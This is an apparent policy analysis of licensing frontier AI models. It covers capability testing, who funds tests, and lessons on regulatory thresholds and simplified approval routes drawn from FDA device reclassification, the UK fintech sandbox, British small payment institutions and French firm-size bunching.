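A law could give every covered model the same test for dangerous capabilities and vary only the paperwork by developer size. A developer would give the authority access to the model and a short description of it. Officials would run a fixed set of hacking and biology tests, with the same threshold for everyone. A small developer whose model scored below the threshold could release it at once. A large one might also have to file a safety framework and an independent audit. Any developer whose model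 scored above the threshold would need a full license and would have to show that its safeguards work.

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 shows that evaluators can already test a model with downloadable weights without a safety case from its developer. CAISI's staff downloaded Z.ai's weights, ran the model on their own servers, and compared it with American models on the same tests.

If the law set the threshold for a full license at 30% on ExploitBench, GLM-5.2, which scored 21.4%, would not need one, but Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview would. At a 20% threshold, GLM-5.2 would need one too, regardless of Z.ai's revenue, and would probably not get it, because anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards. A single standard is therefore hard on open-weight developers of every size once their models become dangerous. Shorter forms would not change this, because the difficulty comes from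 how they release their models.

The test has to be equally demanding for every developer. CAISI switched off the closed models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, but it left every model's built-in refusals in place. When the licensing authority tests an open-weight model, it should remove those refusals too, since attackers can. AISI thinks its testing slightly underestimated open models because it didn't tune its methods to them. A hacking test doesn't measure biological capabilities, so the authority would need a separate test for each serious danger.

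Testing every model would be pointless. A low compute threshold could exempt most of them, but the law would have to include the compute used to train any model the developer had started from. A ten-person company that built a fraud detector could skip the test if it had trained the model only on insurance claims, but not if it had adapted a frontier model. If the frontier model's developer had already passed the test, the authority could test only for what the adaptation changed.

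### Who should pay for the test

The computing for these tests is cheap. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of its 70 short tasks, of up to 2.5 million tokens each, and ten runs at the network attack, of up to 100 million tokens each. At the prices AISI reports, this would cost less than $1,000 for GLM-5.2 and around $1,600 for Opus 4.6. The larger expense is the specialists who design the tests, keep them secret and get the best performance out of each model.

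Suppose the test costs $300,000 per model, including labor. A flat fee would weigh most heavily on small developers, like any fixed cost. In Kaplow's terms, the fee is part of the firm's compliance cost. If taxpayers pay instead, the test costs society just as much, but it no longer keeps a small developer out of the market. Public funding seems fair, since the test mainly protects people who have never used the model.

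An industry levy is another possibility. At a rate of 0.1% of revenue, Z.ai would have paid $105,000 for 2025, while a company with $10 billion in sales would pay $10 million. A levy on AI spending would also cover laboratories that have no sales yet, but spending is harder to check. Letting developers hire their own testers would save public money, but testers who depend on a developer for their next contract have a reason to be lenient.

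If testing were free, developers could repeatedly submit unfinished models instead of testing them themselves, which would delay other applicants. The authority could make the first test of each model free for small developers and charge for repeats.

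## What simplified routes did in other regulated industries

Supporters of a simplified route predict that more small firms will enter a market if applying costs less. No AI licensing regime has run long enough to test this. The closest tests come from medical devices and finance, where regulators eased approval for some products or firms but not for others, so researchers could compare the two groups. Economists have also studied how companies behave near a legal size limit, and those findings are less encouraging.

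### Medical devices that moved to a lighter approval

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes. Makers of Class III devices, the riskiest, generally need full premarket approval backed by clinical evidence. Makers of Class II devices usually need only a "510(k)" clearance, which requires showing that the new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Makers of Class I devices generally just register their facilities. In a survey of 204 mostly young companies, dealing with the FDA cost an average of $75 million for a full approval and $24 million for a 510(k).

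The FDA sometimes moves a whole type of device to a lower regulatory class. Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied 12 types, including daily-wear soft contact lenses, that the agency moved from Class III to Class II on its own initiative. He compared each type after its move with types that the FDA had not moved or had not yet moved over the same years. He used three comparison groups: types with a similar record beforehand, types that treat similar conditions, and types that the FDA moved only later. The groups had followed similar trends before the moves, which suggests that the reclassification caused the later differences.

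Patents and applications for new devices rose by between 140% and more than 300%, depending on the comparison. The number of firms applying to the FDA for the first time rose by 600%, but from only 0.1 firms a year, so a device type that used to attract one newcomer in ten years now attracted about seven. Established device makers moved into these types as well. Matthew Fiedler of the Brookings Institution, discussing an earlier version of the study in *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, wrote that about 30% of the additional devices came from new entrants.

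Firms with the least experience of FDA delays increased their applications by about 850%, while those with the most increased theirs by about 50%. The smallest firms also had the largest rise in patents, but Rogers took his data on company size from stock market records, so these were small listed companies rather than startups. He also checked whether large companies had simply set up subsidiaries. Of 20 new makers of spinal implants, only one was a subsidiary, and half dated from 2011 or later.

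The safety results are less clear. Serious accidents did not change consistently across the comparison groups, but Rogers's preferred comparison suggests a rise in hospitalizations large enough to matter. That rise may reflect more patients using the devices. Rogers could link only three of the 12 device types to insurance claims, too few to adjust the accident counts for use. The study gives good evidence that cheaper approval brings in inexperienced firms, but it does not settle whether this harms patients.

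Rogers also studied devices that moved from Class II to Class I, which replaced permission with registration. First-time entry, measured by patents, rose by 72%, and the price of procedures using the devices fell by about a third. Hospitalizations fell by 61% to 71%, which is surprising because the change removed a safety check.

His explanation is that companies could use FDA clearance as a defense in court, so they had more to fear from lawsuits once the clearance requirement was removed. Two further results support this explanation. Safety improved more at large companies than at small ones, as expected if firms that cannot pay large judgments have less to fear from lawsuits. Safety also did not improve after a later reclassification of devices whose makers had no such defense to lose.

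All these estimates apply to devices that the FDA had judged safe enough to move out of Class III. Among the types in Rogers's analysis of timing, those in use for less than about 30 years when they left Class III tended to become more dangerous relative to similar devices, while older types tended to become safer. The 30-year figure is only a rough guide because it comes from a line drawn through a small number of cases. The pattern makes sense, though, because after decades of use, doctors and engineers know how a device fails.

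Stricter testing has benefits that the number of new entrants doesn't measure. Grennan and Town (2015), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, compared American and European medical device rules and found signs that the stricter US requirements gave buyers valuable information about quality, although testing can also delay entry and raise its cost. An AI authority that requires fewer tests from small developers will know less about their models, and so will the developers' customers.

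### A model with nothing to compare it to

A 510(k) is cheaper largely because the applicant can point to a similar device the FDA already knows. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a short application showing that a new model is no more dangerous than a licensed one. A firm that has lightly adapted a licensed model could show this, but a firm that has trained its own model from scratch would struggle. Two models with the same test scores may fail in different ways, and nobody has settled which similarities matter.

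The comparison would also have to cover how a developer releases its model. GLM-5.2 scored lower than Opus 4.8 at turning known flaws into attacks, but Anthropic can monitor and withdraw Opus, while Z.ai cannot recall downloaded copies of GLM. An authority that compared only the scores would approve GLM, even though it has less control over that model.

Small differences can also add up if each approved model can serve as the comparator for the next. If each new model may be up to 5% better at hacking than the licensed model it cites, then after 15 approvals the latest model could be more than twice as good at hacking as the first, although no single step looked important. The authority could prevent this by comparing every applicant with one fixed reference model and changing the reference only after a full review.

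Maturity is another obstacle. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so by Rogers's rough standard the general-purpose chatbot would be ready for lighter approval in the early 2050s. Calendar age is a poor measure of maturity for a product that reaches hundreds of millions of people within a few years, but new models bring new abilities, which makes some of what people have learned out of date. The evidence from devices applies better to specialized products. Banks have used neural networks to detect card fraud since the 1990s, and regulators know a good deal about how those systems fail.

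The saving would also be much smaller for an AI developer, so it can't be expected to raise entry sevenfold. On the survey's averages, moving from full approval to a 510(k) saved a device maker about $51 million, 17 times the $3 million cost of the application in the earlier AI example.

Rogers suggests requiring small firms to carry liability insurance, so that an insurer has a reason to monitor them even if a court judgment would bankrupt them. This could suit a company selling hiring software. But if a model had a 1% chance of contributing to a $1 billion attack, a fair premium would be at least $10 million, the small developer's entire training budget. A premium that high might be appropriate, because it would show that the product was not worth its risk. However, an insurer would first need to estimate the probability, and it has no history of such attacks to work from.

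### The first applicant waits longest

A new licensing authority will have no past decisions to guide it, so the first applicants may face longer reviews while it learns. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, compared how long the FDA took to approve the first high-risk device of a kind with how long it took to approve later ones. The first devices took 7.2 months longer, a 34% increase. She roughly estimates that a delay of that length costs at least 7% of the cost of bringing such a device to market. Earlier research on drugs found an advantage for the first applicant, so the delay is not inevitable.

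The longer waits, which novel technology did not explain, shortened once the FDA published objective guidelines for a type of device. This suggests that much of the delay came from applicants and officials working out what an application should contain. *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745*, a paper on medical software, draws on Stern's distinction between uncertainty about how a product works and uncertainty about what to file. An authority can do little about the first kind in advance, but it can publish a model application and its test thresholds before it starts accepting applications.

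Stern also found that small firms were less likely to be pioneers. This is consistent with the delay being harder on firms that have trouble raising money, but doesn't prove that, since small firms may also lack the research budget to go first. The comparison also leaves out firms that gave up because of the wait, since only submitted products have approval times.

For the small AI developer that spends $1.5 million a month, an extra 7.2 months would cost $10.8 million, more than it spent on training. The lost time may hurt even more. A delay of 7.2 months uses up roughly 3% of a device's patent, which lasts about 20 years. But open-weight AI models are only months behind the frontier, so the same delay could use up a developer's whole lead.

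Evidence that approval delays reduce innovation is thinner than industry groups suggest. Until 2026, according to a recent review, *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, the claim that Europe's device rules had this effect rested largely on companies' own reports. One of the newer contributions, a mathematical model, predicts that three more years of protection for the riskiest devices would raise development effort aimed at Europe by about 13%, though this figure depends on the model's assumptions.

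### Money raised in the British sandbox

In 2015, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) announced the first regulatory sandbox for financial firms. A participating firm tests its product on a limited number of customers for six months under a restricted authorization, with a case officer to guide it. The firm often applies for permanent authorization afterward. The sandbox combines a provisional license with the kind of close help Salvador proposed for AI entrants.

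*Inside the regulatory sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) followed the first five groups of firms to enter the sandbox, 118 in total. Its main analysis covers 56 of them, excluding firms with missing data and a few that were large or belonged to large companies, such as HSBC. Firms that had entered the sandbox raised about 15% more capital over the next two years than firms that would enter later, or roughly $700,000 at the average deal size. Their chance of raising money in any quarter rose by 3.1 percentage points, from an average of 6.1%. A comparison of 54 of the firms with 158 similar ones that never took part gave almost the same result.

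The 50% and 15% figures are hard to reconcile. If firms raise money in 50% more quarters and the typical deal stays the same size, the total should rise by about 50%. The gap probably arises because Cornelli and colleagues analyzed the logarithm of one plus the amount raised. Since most firms raise nothing in most quarters, the resulting percentage depends partly on the units used to measure that amount. Other statistical methods also gave a positive effect, so the direction looks sound, but the 15% estimate is less reliable.

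A bigger difficulty is that the FCA chose the participants. It looked for genuine innovations that would benefit British consumers, from firms that needed its help. Investors might have backed such firms even without the sandbox. Comparing early entrants with later ones removes much of this bias, because the FCA picked both groups and their fundraising had not diverged before entry. But the comparison cannot show how a sandbox place would affect a firm the FCA would have turned down.

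The sandbox may work partly because it is selective. The extra money came mostly in the first two quarters, while firms were still testing, and Cornelli and colleagues conclude that investors treated admission as a stamp of approval. Admission would mean less to investors if every applicant got in. Some of the money may also have come at the expense of similar firms outside the sandbox, in which case the sandbox redistributed investment more than it increased it.

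Guidance seems to have helped too. Firms whose chief executive had a background in financial law gained less from the sandbox than others, presumably because they needed a case officer's guidance less. An AI authority could offer that guidance to every small applicant if it had the staff. *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), a later version of the study, also reported that participants patented substantially more than comparable firms and were more likely to still be in business.

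This evidence does not measure market entry, because the firms already existed. The size of the benefit relative to a developer's budget also matters for AI. An extra $700,000 would cover the ten-person fraud-detection company's salaries and rent for more than two months, but it would add less than 1% to the budget of a challenger with $100 million to spend.

### Britain's small payment institutions

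A more direct precedent for a small developer's license also comes from Britain. A firm that moves money for customers normally needs full authorization from the FCA. Under *The Payment Services Regulations 2017* (2017), it can register as a small payment institution instead if the payments it handled averaged no more than €3 million a month over the previous 12 months. That figure includes payments made through its British agents. A firm that has operated for less than a year uses projected payments, as the Financial Regulators Complaints Commissioner (2022) explained.

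The law calls this registration, but it is a lighter license because the FCA can refuse applicants. It may refuse only those that fail one of the listed conditions, such as having managers of good repute with suitable skills. The Financial Regulators Complaints Commissioner (2024) described a firm that applied on May 2, 2023, and whose case officer recommended refusal in July. A closed list of conditions gives a newcomer more certainty than the scoring system in the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill.

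In return, the public gives up an important protection. Fully authorized institutions must "safeguard" customers' money by keeping it separate from their own, so that customers can recover it if the firm fails. Safeguarding is optional for small institutions, and remains so under the new rules in the FCA's *PS25/12*. Only 36 small institutions had opted in by October 2025, while 384 fully authorized ones safeguarded funds, according to the FCA's *Information on number of payment firms* (2025).

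Customers can lose a lot even when a firm has a duty to safeguard their money. In a consultation on the new rules, the FCA examined 12 payment and electronic money firms that became insolvent between early 2018 and mid-2023. Together they were missing 65% of the money they owed clients. All 12 were subject to the safeguarding duty, so the figure doesn't directly measure losses at small institutions.

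Whether small institutions grow into full competitors is unknown. They gave up 180 registrations at their own request between 2018 and October 17, 2025, according to annual figures from the FCA (2025), but the figures do not separate firms that may have closed from those that may have moved up to full authorization. In 2024, firms gave up 46 registrations and the FCA revoked eight more. The FCA (2014) told an inquirer that moves from full to small status were "technically difficult to capture in a report."

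Counting registered firms would not show whether a simplified route works, because some registered firms do no business. In December 2025, the FCA cancelled the registration of VictorianFX, which had done no business in more than seven years, as FX News Group's *FCA cancels VictorianFX registration as small payment institution* reported. To learn whether its own route works, an AI authority should record from the first day who applies, who is refused, who starts selling a product and who later moves to a full license.

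The payment limit roughly measures what customers could lose, so a firm below it can do only limited damage. An AI law may not be able to copy this advantage, because neither revenue nor training compute limits the harm from a model that is good at hacking.

### Firms that stop growing at the limit

In France, many labor laws begin to apply when a firm reaches 50 employees. The firm must, for example, set up a works council with its own budget and follow a longer procedure for large layoffs. In a 2016 study of French firms between 1995 and 2007, the economists Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found that far more firms had 49 employees than 50. Economists use the term "bunching" for an unusual number of firms just below a legal threshold.

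The three economists compared actual firm sizes with those an economic model predicts without the laws. The gap implied that the laws cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labor. They estimated the loss to the French economy at 3.4% of national income, but at only 1.3% if wages could fall freely to offset the cost. The headcounts are also open to doubt, because researchers at France's statistical institute found less bunching in payroll records than in tax declarations, which suggests that some firms reported 49 employees while employing more.

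American listed companies behave in a similar way. Some of their disclosure and governance duties depend on their public float, the market value of shares held by outsiders. Michael Ewens, Kairong Xiao and Ting Xu found an unusual number of companies just below several of these thresholds, one of which is $75 million. From how costly the rules would have to be to make staying below worthwhile, they estimated that the rules together cost the median listed company about 4% of its market value.

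This method infers costs from companies' behavior, so it captures costs that surveys miss. But it assumes that companies near the thresholds know their costs and respond sensibly, and it extends the result to companies far from any threshold. Ewens, Xiao and Xu also found that rising regulatory costs explained only a small part of the fall in the number of US listed companies. A rule can therefore be expensive enough that firms avoid it without being the main reason few firms enter.

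When a company keeps 49 employees instead of 55 to stay below a regulatory threshold, the economy loses six jobs. The loss would be worse under AI licensing, because a developer that stays just below the threshold may be one of the few that could have challenged OpenAI.

### Firms that claim to be small

Other firms exceed the size limit but claim to be under it. Small companies pay much lower fees to register chemicals with the European Chemicals Agency, with a discount of up to 95% for the smallest. For years, companies declared their own size and the agency checked some of them later. About half of those it checked had claimed a category they did not qualify for. The rate among all companies claiming to be small may have been lower, because an agency has reason to check doubtful claims first.

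Many of these errors were probably honest, because a subsidiary with 20 employees can easily forget to count its parent's 2,000. The agency billed companies for the fee they should have paid, plus an administrative charge.

If a developer is wrongly treated as small, an AI authority can bill it later for the unpaid fee, but it can't undo the release of a model that should have needed a license. The authority would therefore have to check a developer's size before granting the simplified route, at least where the route removes a safety test. It could, for example, let a developer submit its accounts and ownership structure and get a binding ruling on its status that lasts a year. The ruling would take officials some time, but it would protect an honest startup from finding out after launch that it counts as large because of its investor's other companies.

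False claims about compute would be harder to detect, since outsiders cannot estimate the number of operations in a training run very precisely from the finished model. A developer that used 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP could report 9 × 10^24, under the EU's upper threshold, and still be within the 30% margin of error that the European Commission accepts. The authority could check the reported figure against records from the cloud company that rented out the chips.

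### Stopping a training run just below the line

Developers can stay just below a compute threshold more easily than French firms can stay just below 50 employees. A firm that needs 55 people to fill its orders loses business if it stops at 49, but a developer can end a training run at almost any point, and ending it slightly early makes the model only slightly less capable.

Suppose a developer plans to use 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and needs a license for any run above 10^26. If it stops at 9.9 × 10^25, it gives up about 17% of its compute. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Ho and colleagues estimated, better methods would make up the difference in a little over two months, which is less time than a six-month wait for a license. At the chip prices assumed earlier, the shorter run also saves about $29 million.

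A rule whose application cost deters no one can still deter developers through delay, even at the frontier. This would be hard to detect in data because too few models have come near 10^26 FLOP for a cluster below that threshold to stand out, and compute estimates for individual models are uncertain.

Bunching just below the licensing threshold is a problem because a developer there avoids the whole cost of a license by making its model only slightly less dangerous than that of a competitor just above, which pays in full. Some bunching would do no harm, since a law that leads developers to train slightly weaker models may have achieved part of its purpose.

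### Softening the line

Phased duties reduce the reward for staying small. Suppose a firm keeps 20% of its revenue as profit, and duties costing $3 million a year begin at $50 million in revenue. Just below that threshold, the firm makes $10 million in profit. Once it crosses, it has to reach $65 million in revenue to make that much again, so growing to any point in between lowers its profit. If the same duties start in three steps of $1 million, at $50 million, $65 million and $80 million, the firm needs only $5 million of extra revenue to offset each step. The EU's category of small mid-caps works a little like this.

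The authority can phase in paperwork and fees, but a developer either may release its model today or has to wait. Phasing therefore does least to reduce delay, which matters most to a well-funded challenger. The authority could come closest to phasing in the delay by shortening its deadline for firms that have only just crossed the threshold.

Applying a limit to a firm's average keeps the firm from losing its status because of one good month. Once a British payment firm has registered as small, its monthly average over any 12-month period must stay within the €3 million limit, according to *Registration as a small payment institution*, a section of the 2017 regulations. If a firm starts at €1 million a month and grows by 10% a month, it passes €3 million in month 13, but its average doesn't pass the limit until month 18, when it handles about €5.1 million a month. The firm can use the five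 extra months to prepare an application. Averaging doesn't help a company of steady size, which has just as much reason to stay under the limit.

An average over several years, such as the FRONTIER Act's 36 months, smooths revenue further but takes longer to reflect fast growth, which is normal in AI. Averaging makes no sense for the compute used to train a single model, because a training run happens once, and a model that can attack a power grid is just as dangerous even if its developer's previous three models could not.

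A grace period gives a company time to comply after it crosses a threshold. Under many of France's staff thresholds, duties now begin only after a firm has been at or above the threshold for five years in a row. A British payment firm that outgrows small status has 30 days to apply for full authorization if it wants to keep operating. The French delay is acceptable for works councils, which are not urgent, but it would be reckless for a dangerous model. The British period would be too short for a developer that had to gather test results.

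Postponement by itself saves a firm only a small part of the application cost. At an interest rate of 10%, paying $3 million a year later is worth about $270,000. The main benefit of postponement is that the firm can keep selling. If the authority takes six months to decide and the grace period lasts three, the small developer in the earlier example would have to stop selling for three months while still paying $4.5 million in running costs. A provisional license would let it keep selling its existing product during those months, and it could hold back new models until the decision.

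Affiliate rules, such as the simple British rule that counts agents' payments, do not make the line between small and large developers less abrupt. They can make it more abrupt, because an investment from a large company may turn a startup into a large developer overnight. A grace period after a change of ownership would soften this, provided it excluded large companies that bought a startup to use its exemption.

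Requirements based on a compute threshold need to be phased in as compute increases. A law could require every developer that uses more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP to register and take a short test for dangerous capabilities, and reserve the full license for models that exceed 10^26 FLOP or fail the test. A developer that planned a run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP could still avoid the license by stopping at 9.9 × 10^25, but it would have to take the test. To avoid both, it would have to train with a quarter of the planned compute, and at the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, making up the loss would take 16 months instead of two.
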